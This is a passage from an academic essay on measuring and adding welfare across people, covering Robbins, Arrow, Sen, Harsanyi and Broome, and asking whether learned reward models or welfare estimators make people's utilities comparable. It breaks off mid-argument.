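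Many such answers can form a cardinal scale if they meet conditions like those in Debreu's theorem about choice rates, with judgements of step size in place of the rates. One condition is that if the step from A to B is judged at least as big as the step from D to E, and the step from B to C at least as big as the step from E to F, then the whole step from A to C must be judged at least as big as the one from D to F.

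The assumption that people understand "bigger step" as a difference is harder to justify. If someone compared ratios instead, their answers could satisfy the same conditions, but the resulting scale would be the logarithm of the one they had in mind.

Choosing between whole packages is easier, since the judge need only decide which is better. Additive conjoint measurement is the theory of how such choices can yield a scale. Debreu proved a central theorem in 1960, and a 1971 textbook by David Krantz and colleagues, *Foundations of Measurement*, gave a version that needs less mathematical structure.

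Suppose a judge ranks packages that specify Ann's free hours each week and whether Ben's nights are noisy or quiet. The judge finds the two packages in each row equally good:

| Ann's free hours if Ben's nights are noisy | Ann's free hours if Ben's nights are quiet |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 12 | 5 |
| 22 | 12 |

In the first row, raising Ann from 0 hours to 5 makes up for Ben's noisy nights. Raising her from 5 to 12 makes up for the same loss in the second row, as does raising her from 12 to 22 in the third. The three steps are therefore equal in value, so 0, 5, 12 and 22 hours score 0, 1, 2 and 3. These scores show that extra hours matter less as Ann gets more of them, though the judge only compared packages.

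The method works if the value of a package is the sum of one part for Ann and one for Ben. The judge's ranking of Ann's situations must then not depend on Ben's, and the judge's trade-offs must be consistent. Let (A₁, B₀) be the package with Ann in situation A₁ and Ben in situation B₀. Consistency means that if (A₁, B₀) ties with (A₀, B₁), and (A₂, B₁) ties with (A₁, B₂), then (A₂, B₀) must tie with (A₀, B₂). When values are sums, each tie is an equation, and adding the first two and cancelling the shared terms gives the third. Debreu showed that with three or more people, a stronger independence condition can replace this consistency condition. The judge's ranking of any group's situations must not depend on the situations of everyone else. Both versions also require a rich enough supply of situations.

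Whitfill and Slocum prove a related theorem about preferences between whole language models, using the axioms for gambles. The value of a model is a sum over prompts, and the reply scores are unique except that

r(x, y) may become k·r(x, y) + m(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the reply, k is a positive number common to all prompts, and m(x) can differ for each prompt. If we substitute people for prompts, this is exactly the condition for comparable units without comparable levels. Conjoint measurement gives the same kind of uniqueness. Comparisons of packages that cover several people could therefore supply both things that a utilitarian sum lacks: magnitudes for each person and an exchange rate between people.

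However, the exchange rate depends on the judge. Ben's quiet nights were worth five of Ann's hours because the judge was willing to trade them at that rate. A judge who cared twice as much about Ann would have accepted fewer hours and could still have met every condition. The judge also does not have to be a utilitarian. A prioritarian who adds square roots of welfare, as in the example based on Sen's objection, would meet the conditions too, and the resulting scores would favour policy Y although total welfare is higher under X. We would have to know that the judge ranks packages by total welfare before we could interpret the scores as welfare.

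Comparing packages of experiences within one life avoids this problem because it involves no trade-offs between people, but for the same reason it provides no exchange rate between them. The Center for AI Safety's wellbeing study asked language models to compare bundles of options. According to *Do bots feel bad?*, the comparisons suggest that the models' preferences have cardinal structure as well as order. This is evidence about magnitudes only within each model's own preferences.

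Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, sets a higher standard for adding welfare. We can add lengths because we can lay two rods end to end and measure the result. Nebel argues that a sum of well-being needs a similarly natural way of joining things that have it, and considers several candidates, such as joining stretches of time within a life, or whole lives led side by side or one after another. Conjoint measurement needs no such operation, but it leaves open why the sum it produces, rather than some relabelling of that sum, should count as the total amount of welfare.

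### Where does bad become good?

A utilitarian sum needs a zero point only when the number of people varies. Suppose one policy leads to two people who each score 5, and another leads to three people who each score 3. The totals are 10 and 9. Adding 2 to every score, which a cardinal scale permits, changes the totals to 14 and 15 and reverses the choice.

*Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) describes the same problem for software agents that learn from rewards. If an agent exists for a fixed number of steps, adding a constant to every reward changes the total by the same amount whatever the agent does, so its behaviour stays the same. If the agent's actions affect how long it exists, the sign of the rewards matters, because positive rewards favour a longer existence and negative rewards a shorter one.

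Pairwise questions usually avoid the zero point on purpose. The video study's instructions told workers to pick the less unpleasant clip if both were unpleasant. The answers don't reveal whether a worker found both clips pleasant or both unpleasant, so the sign of a score learned from them has no meaning. The same is true of the ETHICS scores, including the −1.7 for a cup that is half empty.

Asking people to rate their lives doesn't settle where the zero point belongs either. Surveys often use a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, and the Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) explains why each place for the zero point is contested. If it is at 0, no life can count as bad, even one of constant agony, because nobody can report a lower score. If well-being consists in life satisfaction, there is a principled reason to put it at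 5, since someone in the middle is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. But then every year at 4 counts as worse than no life at all, which seems too harsh. Any point in between looks arbitrary. Ten years at 4 would be worth −10 points with the zero point at 5, +20 with it at 2, and +40 with it at 0.

The threshold θ₀, which Fageot and colleagues estimate from the data rather than fix in advance, is also a kind of neutral level, at which people switch from unfavourable to favourable ratings. Its meaning depends on how people understand the rating question. If they call a life "good" when it is better than their neighbours' lives, θ₀ marks an average life, and adding a person with such a life to the population would add nothing to the total.

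#### A zero for language models

The Center for AI Safety reports a zero point for language models that separates good experiences from bad ones. Some tasks score close to zero, including legal and compliance work (+0.13), handling nonsensical input (−0.04) and writing bad news (−0.12). The Center's AI Wellbeing Index, which measures the share of interactions that don't produce confidently negative experiences, depends on where that zero lies. If the zero were 0.2 points lower, nonsensical input and bad news would both count as positive.

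Most of the data behind the scale are forced choices. *Do bots feel bad?* describes how researchers put records of two conversations into a model's context, as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which experience made it "more happy / less sad". They collected such answers from 56 models, using images and audio clips as well as text. These choices determine only the differences between utilities, so locating the zero point requires another technique and additional assumptions.

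Two other measures in the study refer to a neutral level more directly. The researchers asked each model to rate an experience from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "neither happy nor unhappy". Across 42 models, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the utilities from the choices. The researchers also gave models a tool for ending a conversation, and models were more likely to use it in conversations with low utility.

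These correlations support the order of the scores more than the zero. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so the results would be the same wherever the zero was placed. A better test of the zero would check whether experiences near it get ratings of 4, and whether models become indifferent between continuing and stopping at about the same point. But a helpful assistant may continue a bad conversation because the user needs an answer, which would put the stopping point below the zero.

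*Do bots feel bad?* raises further doubts about the stop button. The link with utility was much stronger in some models than in others. Models may also have learned which topics are inappropriate, and this could lead them both to end a conversation and to report that it made them sad. The researchers didn't test whether manipulating the models' internal states would make them stop, and they offered no equivalent way to prolong a good conversation. The review also argues that the evidence doesn't distinguish pleasant and unpleasant states from preferences, value judgements or role-play. A zero on a scale of preferences would have to mean something else, perhaps indifference between having an experience and not having it.

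The same ambiguity arises for people. A researcher could ask Ann whether an hour was pleasant or unpleasant, or whether she would rather have skipped it. An hour at the dentist may be unpleasant, but she wouldn't skip it if that meant keeping the toothache. Telling her that the tooth will heal either way should bring the two answers closer together. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* considers a zero based on whether someone would prefer an experience to nothing, but objects that pain and pleasure would still feel different to a person who knew exactly when they would die. The two answers may differ more for a whole life, because someone whose days are mostly unpleasant can still be glad to be alive. An estimator trained on the pleasantness of single moments would put the zero in a different place than that person would.

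## What does welfare economics require before utilities may be added?

Even if we had a trustworthy cardinal utility scale for Ann and another for Ben, we still wouldn't know how many of her units equal one of his. Economists have argued about this conversion rate since the 1930s, first about whether any observation could establish it, and later about what information they can use to rank policies without it.

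### Robbins and the rich man's pound

The British economist Lionel Robbins began the modern dispute in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) by attacking a popular argument for redistribution. According to the argument, people value an extra pound less as they get richer, so an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. Moving money from rich to poor would therefore raise total utility, as long as production didn't suffer. Robbins objected that the comparison between rich and poor doesn't follow, because the premise only describes how one person values money at different incomes.

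Robbins argued that we can settle whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices by asking A or watching what A buys. But asking can't settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, because each might claim to get more. Neither can observe the other's mind, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction. Economists don't need this comparison to explain trade. To explain why somebody buys a loaf from a baker, they need only the order of each person's preferences.

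Robbins then imagined a visitor who insists that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. We might find this hateful, but we couldn't prove that he was wrong or that we were right. On this view, treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is a convention that is useful in public finance.

This is a demanding standard of evidence. By the same reasoning, a scream would be evidence of noise but not of pain, yet few people doubt that a stranger with a crushed hand is worse off than one with a paper cut. Robbins granted that we make such comparisons every day, but he thought the assumptions behind them were conventional because they varied across times and places. That is a convincing objection to the assumption of equal capacity, which the redistribution argument uses without evidence, but a less convincing one to every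 comparison between two people.

Robbins thought economists should still assume that people have equal capacities for satisfaction and explore what follows, although he considered the justification for this assumption "more ethical than scientific" (quoted in Hammond (1991), *Interpersonal comparisons of utility*). He wanted economists to state the assumption openly, by saying that a given policy raises social welfare if people have equal capacities. In a 1938 comment, reprinted in a later collection as Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his differences with other economists "very slender". He described his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism".

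Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* cites the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wrote that Robbins had persuaded the whole economics profession that comparisons of utility between people are "meaningless". The profession did move that way, though not at once. According to *Values in Economic Science*, a vocal part of it resisted Robbins until 1939, when the New Welfare Economics began to eliminate such comparisons.

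### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow took the stronger position that Putnam attributed to Robbins. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) he wrote that the comparison of utilities between people "has no meaning", a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He also saw no meaning relevant to welfare comparisons in measuring one person's utility. He therefore built his theory on rankings alone, and asked for a method of turning everyone's rankings into a social ranking that meets four conditions:

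1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and always returns a complete ranking without cycles.
2. If everyone prefers x to y, x ranks above y. Economists call this the weak Pareto principle.
3. The social order of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
4. No one person's preferences decide the social ranking in every case.

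Arrow proved that no method meets all four conditions when there are at least two people and three outcomes. Majority voting, for instance, fails the first. If one voter ranks three outcomes in the order x, y, z, another in the order y, z, x, and a third in the order z, x, y, then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by two votes to one.

The reason for the theorem is easy to see with two people. If we also assume that two outcomes are equally good whenever each person is equally well off in both, the social ranking can depend only on people's utilities in the outcomes, as Blackorby and Bossert (2004) explain in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. Suppose Ann prefers one outcome and Ben prefers the other. Their rankings alone don't show whether Ann would gain a lot and Ben lose a little, or the reverse. A method that follows Ann's preference in one such conflict must therefore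 follow it in all of them, which makes her a dictator. The same is true for Ben.

Declaring every conflict a tie doesn't work either. Write each outcome as a pair of utilities, with Ann's first. Ann prefers (2, 1) to (0, 2) and Ben prefers the reverse, so those two tie. They also disagree about (1, 0) and (0, 2), so those tie as well. Then (2, 1) must tie with (1, 0), although both people are better off in (2, 1).

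### Why better scales for each person don't help

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen took the theorem as a sign that rankings hold too little information, and considered what richer information would change. He proved that the impossibility remains even if each person has a cardinal utility scale, as long as utilities cannot be compared between people (see Baccelli 2022, *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*).

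Cardinal scales record the sizes of a person's gains and losses only relative to that person's other gains and losses. That comparison takes at least three outcomes, and the independence condition lets us look at only two. Suppose Ann has 3 in x and 1 in y, while Ben has 0 in x and 1 in y. Multiplying Ann's scores by 50 and subtracting 50 turns them into 100 and 0. Dividing Ben's by 100 turns them into 0 and 0.01. Both changes are positive affine transformations, so the new numbers carry the same information as the old. Such a transformation can turn any two unequal scores into any other two in the same order, because two points determine a straight line. So a method that follows Ann's preference over Ben's in one conflict must again do so in all of them.

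Choices between gambles could therefore give everybody on Earth a perfect von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, and Arrow's conditions would still rule out every method. (Harsanyi's aggregation theorem derives a weighted sum from such scales, but leaves the weights open.)

### Testing a rule by relabelling

Sen used permissible relabelling, which distinguishes one type of scale from another, to test rules for ranking outcomes. The social ranking must stay the same under every relabelling of people's utilities that preserves the information in them. A ranking that changes under such a relabelling depends on something the utilities don't measure.

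We can use the example of Ann and Ben to test two rules, the utilitarian sum and leximin. Leximin ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is, and breaks ties by comparing the next worst off.

| Relabelling | Ann in x and y | Ben in x and y | Sum favours | Leximin favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 and 1 | 0 and 1 | x (3 against 2) | y |
| Multiply Ben's scores by 5 | 3 and 1 | 0 and 5 | y (6 against 3) | y |
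| Multiply everyone's scores by 5 | 15 and 5 | 0 and 5 | x (15 against 10) | y |
| Add 10 to Ben's scores | 3 and 1 | 10 and 11 | x (13 against 12) | x |
| Replace 3 with 1.5 for everyone | 1.5 and 1 | 0 and 1 | y (2 against 1.5) | y |

If Ann's and Ben's units aren't comparable, multiplying Ben's scores by 5 changes nothing real, but it reverses the ranking by sum. Adding 10 to Ben's scores doesn't affect which total is larger, but it reverses the leximin ranking because Ann replaces Ben as the worst off in x. The change in the last row preserves the order of all the scores across both people. Leximin depends only on this order, so its ranking stays the same, but the ranking by sum changes because Ann's gain has shrunk.

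Applying the same test to every permissible relabelling gives the main results:

| Information | Relabellings that change nothing | Rules it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | Any increasing relabelling, different for each person | Only dictatorship (Arrow) |
| Cardinal, no comparison | A multiplier and a constant, both different for each person | Only dictatorship (Sen) |
| Ordinal, comparable levels | Any increasing relabelling, the same for everyone | Leximin, but not sums |
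| Cardinal, comparable units | The same multiplier for everyone, a different constant for each person | The utilitarian sum, but not leximin |
| Cardinal, comparable levels and units | The same multiplier and constant for everyone | Both the sum and leximin |

The first two rows assume the weak Pareto principle and that tiny changes in utility don't cause jumps in the social ranking. Utilitarianism requires comparable units of utility but not comparable levels, and leximin requires the reverse.

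### From comparable units to the sum

The table shows that utilities can be summed when their units are comparable across people. In 1977 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved that when utilities are cardinal with comparable units, the sum is the only ranking of utilities that satisfies two ethical conditions (Morreau and Weymark, 2016, *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*). The first is anonymity, under which swapping people's utilities makes an outcome neither better nor worse. The second is the strong Pareto principle, under which an outcome is better if someone gains and nobody loses.

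Blackorby and colleagues give a proof that needs only the weak Pareto principle and the freedom to add a different constant to each person's scores. For two people, the proof takes a few lines and compares (5, 1) with (2, 4), which both total 6.

- By anonymity, (2, 4) is as good as (4, 2), so we can compare (5, 1) with (4, 2) instead.
- Subtract 4 from both of Ann's scores and 1 from both of Ben's. The comparison becomes (1, 0) against (0, 1).
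- Those two are swaps of each other, so by anonymity they tie, and so do the original outcomes.

Outcomes with equal totals are therefore equally good. An outcome with a larger total is better. For example, (6, 2) is better than (5, 1) because both people are better off, and (5, 1) is as good as (2, 4), so (6, 2) is also better than (2, 4). With more people, one repeats the sorting and subtracting until only zeros remain.

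An egalitarian would object to the subtraction. In (5, 1) Ben is four points behind Ann, and in (4, 2) he is only two behind. The subtraction erases that difference. This is legitimate if levels aren't comparable, since "four points behind" then has no meaning. But anyone who thinks that we can tell who is worse off, and that it matters, won't find the theorem persuasive, because the subtraction removes facts they consider relevant.

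The economist Eric Maskin proved in 1978 that the sum can also be derived when levels and units are both comparable. His theorem applies to three or more people and adds two conditions to anonymity and strong Pareto. The first is that if a change affects only Ann and Ben, the welfare of a third person, Carol, must not influence whether it is an improvement. The second is that the ranking must be continuous, so tiny changes in utility can't cause jumps. Leximin fails the second condition. It ranks (1, 100) above (1, 2), but raising the 1 in the second outcome to 1.001 reverses the ranking, even though the other person still has 98 points less in that outcome.

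Maskin's result also excludes prioritarian rules that many people find attractive, such as adding the square roots of welfare. In the earlier example, policy X gave Ann 16 and Ben 0, and policy Y gave them 9 and 4. The square roots add up to 4 under X and 5 under Y, so Y ranks higher. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing real if the zero is arbitrary, but the totals become 20.77 under X and 20.64 under Y, which reverses the ranking. This rule therefore needs a meaningful zero as well as comparable units.

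Blackorby and colleagues consider this an important advantage of utilitarianism over similar rules, and it is one when nobody knows where the zero belongs. But needing less information doesn't make a rule ethically better, and a prioritarian who had good evidence about the zero would have no reason to ignore that evidence.

### A range of exchange rates

Sen developed a case between full comparability and none, called partial comparability, in which we know the exchange rate between people's utilities only within a range. One outcome is better than another if its total is larger at every rate in the range. If one outcome has the larger total at some rates and the other has it at others, the two remain unranked.

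In the example of Ann and Ben, let one of Ben's units be worth k of Ann's. If we move from y to x, Ann gains 2 of her units and Ben loses one of his, so the total rises if k is below 2. Knowing that k is between 0.5 and 1.5 is therefore enough to conclude that x is better. If we know only that k is between 1 and 5, the total could rise or fall, so the sum doesn't settle the choice.

Sen's example was the burning of Rome. We can judge that Nero's enjoyment did not outweigh the suffering of all the other Romans without knowing exactly how their units of welfare compare. Suppose Nero gained 10 points and 1,000 other Romans lost 5 each. The fire raised total welfare only if one of Nero's points was worth more than 500 of theirs. The same reasoning applies to Putnam's example against Robbins, in which $1,000 goes either to someone close to starvation or to Bill Gates.

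With many people, there is a simple test for the worst case. Let G be the winners' total gains and L the losers' total losses, in the original scores. If each person's multiplier can lie anywhere between a lowest value, l, and a highest value, h, the total is certain to rise when

G / L > h / l.

A policy does worst when every winner's units count as little as possible and every loser's count as much as possible. Suppose one person's units may be worth up to three times another's. A policy with gains of 40 and losses of 10 passes, because its gains are four times its losses. A policy with gains of 25 and losses of 10 remains undecided, because its gains are only 2.5 times its losses.

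When the range shrinks to a single rate, the ordinary utilitarian sum settles every comparison. When any positive rate is possible, a change counts as an improvement only if someone gains and nobody loses. Narrowing the range can settle more comparisons but never reverses one already settled.

Partial comparability avoids Arrow's theorem because it gives up the demand for a complete ranking. It doesn't fully answer Robbins's objection, since someone must still choose the range of exchange rates between people's utilities, and the visitor in his example, who believes in caste, would choose a wide one. But people who could never agree on a single rate may agree that it lies between a third and three, which is enough to rank some policies.

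### Can comparison be avoided altogether?

Some methods instead violate independence but meet the rest of Arrow's conditions. The best known is the Borda count, in which each person gives an outcome one point for every outcome ranked below it. If Ann prefers x and Ben prefers y, the two outcomes tie at one point each. Adding a third outcome, z, can break the tie in either direction, even though neither person changes their ranking of x against y. If Ann places z between x and y while Ben places it last, x wins by 3 points to 2. If Ann places z last and Ben places it between y and x, y wins by 3 to 2.

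Baccelli accepts that the Borda count, which uses only rankings, can produce a social choice without comparing anyone's welfare. But it does compare people in another way, by treating the number of outcomes that Ann ranks between x and y as equivalent to the same number for Ben. That number is a poor measure of welfare because it depends on which outcomes are listed. Rescaling each person's cardinal utilities to run from 0 to 1 also gives up independence, because the result depends on each person's best and worst outcomes.

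A more surprising solution is to multiply utilities instead of adding them, which keeps the independence condition. Suppose Ann has 3 in x and 1 in y, and Ben has 1 in x and 2 in y. The products are 3 and 2, so x wins. If we multiply Ben's scores by 5, the products become 15 and 10, and x still wins. With sums, the winner would have switched from x (4 against 3) to y (11 against 8). Multiplying one person's scores by any factor scales both products equally, so the ranking doesn't depend on the exchange rate between people's utilities.

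However, this method needs a true zero for each person, and everyone's utility must be above it. Adding 10 to Ann's scores changes the products to 13 and 22, which reverses the result. The method also compares proportional changes between people, so going from 1 to 2 counts as much for one person as going from 50 to 100 does for another. Baccelli concludes that social choice does require some comparison between people, as was long claimed, but not always one of welfare levels or differences. None of these methods helps a utilitarian, because none ranks outcomes by total welfare.

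### Numbers without a scale

Sen's framework shows what follows if units are comparable, but it doesn't explain what makes them comparable. "Cardinal unit comparability" names a set of relabellings. A researcher can attach that name to any list of scores and then add them under the theorems. Blackorby and Bossert argue that we must allow comparisons to get reasonable principles. That is a reason to want comparisons, but it isn't evidence that we have them. Baccelli notes that debates about who should make the comparisons, how, and why have usually ended inconclusively.

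Morreau and Weymark attribute part of the problem to the framework's representation of welfare as numbers without units. A length of 40 means nothing without a unit such as metres or feet. Sen himself noted one consequence in 1977. If everyone's score doubles, everyone may be better off or the unit may have halved, and the framework treats both cases the same way.

Their example becomes concrete if utility is life expectancy. In outcome x, Ann can expect 40 years and Ben 70. In outcome y, each can expect 50. Suppose society regards 25 years as the minimum acceptable. If everyone reaches the minimum, it prefers the outcome with more total years. Otherwise, it prefers the outcome whose worst-off person has more. Everyone reaches the minimum here, so society prefers x, which has a total of 110 years compared with 100 in y.

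Now suppose the same four numbers are in half-years. Ann can expect only 20 years in x, which is below the minimum, so society should choose y. Both choices are sensible, but the standard framework requires the same numbers to always give the same ranking, so no rule in that framework can produce both.

Morreau and Weymark address this by attaching a scale to each person's numbers. A scale specifies which numbers are possible and what they mean. Two sets of scores then have to produce the same ranking only if they describe the same welfare. If a researcher converts years to half-years, the minimum also changes from 25 to 50, and the choice stays the same.

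This change removes most of the force of the d'Aspremont–Gevers theorem. Its proof subtracted different amounts from Ann's and Ben's scores to turn (5, 1) and (4, 2) into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are swaps of each other. On the new scales, Ann's 1 stands for her old 5 and Ben's 1 for his old 2. Swapping the numbers would therefore change people's welfare, so anonymity no longer implies a tie. Morreau and Weymark find that a society can choose any ranking that meets the ethical conditions on one scale, and the invariance requirement then only translates that ranking to other scales. A utilitarian who accepts this has to defend adding on ethical grounds, because adding no longer follows from the measurement scale.

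The reply doesn't supply the missing comparisons, which would have to come from an interpretation of the utility numbers. If utility is life expectancy, a year for Ann is as long as a year for Ben, so the interpretation determines how her units compare with his. If utility is pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences, someone has to specify what a given number stands for in each person's life. Morreau and Weymark leave that open and remark that the question has received little attention.

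Their freedom to choose a rule also depends on knowing the scale. Someone who knows that the scores are in years can use a minimum of 25. This isn't possible with two columns of numbers whose zeros are unknown, so Sen's stricter test remains the right one in that case. Scores from a welfare estimator have the same problem, because the training labels don't specify what any number stands for in a person's life.

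## Does scoring everyone with one model make people comparable?

Economists struggled to compare Ann's utility with Ben's because each person's preferences produce a separate scale. A learned welfare estimator seems to avoid this problem because one network scores the descriptions of everyone, so a 3 for Ann and a 3 for Ben come from the same function. The scores therefore seem to share a scale, which would let us add them.

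*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) trains a language model to write statements that people with different opinions can endorse. A single reward model predicts how much each person would agree with a candidate statement, given that person's own opinion. The researchers then combine these predictions into a group score, assuming "for simplicity" that preferences are cardinal and comparable between participants. Their method allows several ways of combining the predictions, from a plain sum, which they use for the main results, to a rule based only on the most dissenting member.

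Scoring everyone with one model gives that assumption some support, though less than a sum needs.

### What a shared ranking settles

Suppose an annotator ranks Ben, who has hay fever in a cold flat, above Ann, who has a migraine in a warm one. The annotator has judged that Ben is better off than Ann, which is a comparison of their welfare levels. Economists call such judgements extended sympathy.

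Arrow had written in 1951 that comparing utilities between people has no meaning. He was more open to it in a 1978 essay, later translated into Spanish as *La simpatía extendida y la posibilidad de la elección social* (Arrow, 2014). He pointed out that a sick person can prefer to be well even if no cure exists, so people can have preferences about things they could never choose. He then suggested counting everything that affects a person's satisfaction as one of their goods. The list would include the ability to enjoy wine and tell one from another, as well as the wine. Once the list is complete, nothing is left to make two people respond differently, so one utility function fits everybody:

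u(x, i) = u[Gᵢ(x)],

where x is a state of society and Gᵢ(x) is everything that x implies for person i, including that person's tastes.

A welfare estimator has the same form, with the description as Gᵢ(x) and the network as u. In the best case, the network orders all descriptions correctly, so each score equals h(w), where w is the person's true welfare and h is some unknown increasing function. Ann and Ben are scored by the same network, so h is the same for both. Their welfare levels are therefore comparable, and if Ben's score is higher than Ann's, Ben is better off. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) applies the same classification to the reported utilities that an AI planner would rely on.

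### The same ranking with a different total

Knowing that h is the same for everyone doesn't tell us its shape, and a sum depends on the shape. Suppose a council can afford either a bypass, which would give Ann a quiet street, or a clinic, which would treat Ben's bad back. One model scores Ann's situation with and without the bypass, and Ben's with and without the clinic. A second model returns the square root of each of those scores.

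| Policy and model | Ann | Ben | Total | Worst-off person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass, first model | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Clinic, first model | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Bypass, second model | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinic, second model | 2.24 | 2 | 4.24 | 2 |

The two models give the same ranking in every comparison, within a life and between lives, so no test of ranking could distinguish them. But total welfare is higher with the bypass under the first model and with the clinic under the second. Under a rule that gives priority to the worst-off person, the clinic is the better choice in both models, because Ben is always worse off than Ann and the clinic helps him.

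This conclusion about learned models is inferred from much older theorems, which allow leximin but not a sum when only levels are comparable. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines a set of utilities as comparable precisely when they can be interpreted as amounts of a common unit. Scoring everyone with the same network doesn't provide such a unit.

Level comparisons alone allow very few rules. In the example, Ann is better off than Ben under both policies, but they prefer different ones. A common relabelling can turn 1, 4, 5 and 9 into any other four numbers in the same order. A rule that sides with Ben must therefore side with the worse-off person in every conflict of this pattern, even if that person gains almost nothing and the other loses a great deal, while a rule that sides with Ann must always side with the better-off person. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and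 the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove that under a few further conditions, such as ignoring the welfare of people with nothing at stake, the only rules left are leximin and its mirror image, which gives priority to the best-off person.

Arrow found this too restrictive, giving the example of saving for future generations. We usually expect them to be richer than we are, so a rule that favours the worst off would forbid any investment for them, yet most people think some investment is worthwhile. To judge that, we have to compare the size of our loss with the size of their gain.

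### Imagining being everyone

*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) finds the same division between two theories of justice. The philosopher John Rawls assumed that welfare is ordinally comparable between people and judged a society by its worst-off member. Harsanyi wanted to add up cardinal utilities and used a thought experiment to make them comparable.

Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the argument. An impartial observer has to evaluate policies without knowing which member of society they will be. The observer has an equal chance of being each person, and would have that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If the observer's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the value of a policy is

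W = (1/n)·(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ),

where n is the number of people and Uᵢ is the utility of being person i under that policy. Harsanyi also assumed a principle of acceptance: when the observer compares two ways of being Ben, the observer's preference must match Ben's own.

The observer's scale has units that apply across people because the observer considers gambles between lives. Let being Ben without the clinic score 0 and being Ann on the quiet street score 1. Suppose one observer finds being Ben with the clinic as good as a 40% chance of being Ann on the quiet street and a 60% chance of being Ben without the clinic. Being Ben with the clinic then scores 0.4. If the same observer scores being Ann on the noisy street at 0.5, the bypass averages 0.5 and the clinic 0.45. A more cautious observer might score being Ben with the clinic at 0.6 and being Ann on the noisy street at 0.7, which raises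 the clinic's average to 0.65 and reverses the choice.

Both observers rank the four lives in the same order, and both respect what Ann and Ben want for themselves. They differ only in their willingness to take risks. Mongin and Pivato credit the economist Prasanta Pattanaik with noticing in 1968 that Harsanyi's theorem builds in the observer's own attitude to risk, so different observers can arrive at different sums. An estimator trained on rankings has even less information, because its annotators did not consider gambles between lives.

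Level comparisons would be enough to fix the exchange rate if we already had a cardinal welfare scale for Ann and another for Ben. Two exact ties would then connect the scales, just as the freezing and boiling points of water connect Celsius to Fahrenheit. If Ann at 2 is as well off as Ben at 1, and Ann at 6 is as well off as Ben at 3, then four of her units equal two of his. A shared ranking could therefore be very useful once other evidence had established the magnitudes within each life. But it would have to include ties between people, and the ETHICS labels contain no ties.

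### One function, many rankings

So far we have assumed that the model's ranking covers everyone. A model can score everyone without containing a single ranking that covers them all, as the philosopher John Broome showed in reply to Harsanyi. Harsanyi had argued that the same psychological laws apply to everyone, so a complete account of what causes people's preferences would give one universal function. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, accepts that this function would be universal but points out that it would represent a different ranking for each set of causes, with nothing connecting these rankings.

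In one of his examples, the weight that a person gives to comfort, c, over excitement, e, grows with age, t:

U = (t/100)·ln c + (1 − t/100)·ln e.

Dividing by t/100 gives a second function:

V = ln c + (100/t − 1)·ln e.

At any given age, U and V rank all combinations of comfort and excitement identically, so people's choices can't show which is right. These choices don't even settle who is better off. Suppose a 50-year-old has 10 units of each good and a 25-year-old has 8. Under U, the older person scores higher, by 2.30 to 2.08. Under V, the younger person does, by 8.32 to 4.61.

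The reward model in the 2022 agreement study takes a person's opinion as an input, much as Broome's function takes their age. If each training comparison involved two statements judged by the same participant, we could multiply the scores of everyone who holds a certain opinion by four and still predict which statement each of them prefers. Those people would then count four times as much in the sum. A network might keep the scales roughly aligned because it gives similar inputs similar scores, but that alignment would come from its architecture. To learn even the level comparisons from data, the model needs judgements that compare one person's situation with another's.

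### When people rank lives differently

Researchers could collect such judgements by asking annotators whether they would rather be Ann, with her tastes and circumstances, or Ben, with his. Philosophers call the answers extended preferences. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) see nothing incoherent in these preferences, since people can have preferences about things they know to be untrue. They also think some comparisons of welfare are obviously correct. For example, a child who gets a mosquito net in a malarial region can expect to gain far more than a donor loses by giving $5. But they doubt that extended preferences can be the basis for such comparisons.

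One reason is that people have different extended preferences. In an example from Broome, Olga values intellectual achievement more than money, and Neil values money more. Harsanyi thought that a full description of two lives, including the causes of each person's tastes, would remove such disagreements. But Olga can still prefer being an academic with an academic's tastes to being a banker with a banker's tastes, while Neil prefers the reverse, because a fuller description doesn't change what either of them values. This is also a problem for Arrow's idea that one function would fit everybody once the list of goods was complete.

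Somebody then has to combine the different rankings into one, and *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) shows that a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to this task. It also considers a rule, advocated by Matthew Adler, that counts one life as at least as good as another only if everyone's extended preferences agree. This rule leaves a huge number of lives unranked. The ETHICS researchers similarly discarded scenarios on which workers disagreed. But the trained network gives every scenario a score, so it also ranks pairs on which people would not agree.

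Greaves and Lederman's main objection concerns theories on which welfare consists in getting what one prefers. Suppose Ann and Ben each prefer policy P to policy Q for themselves. Suppose also that everyone would rather be Ann under Q than Ben under P, and would rather be Ben under Q than Ann under P. If we respect both the preferences between policies and the preferences about whom to be, the ranking is circular, because Ann under P is better off than Ann under Q, who is better off than Ben under P, who is better off than Ben under Q, who is better off than Ann under P.

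Harsanyi's principle of acceptance would prevent the circle by making everyone agree with Ann about Ann's life and with Ben about Ben's. However, Greaves and Lederman argue that a defender of extended preferences faces a trilemma:

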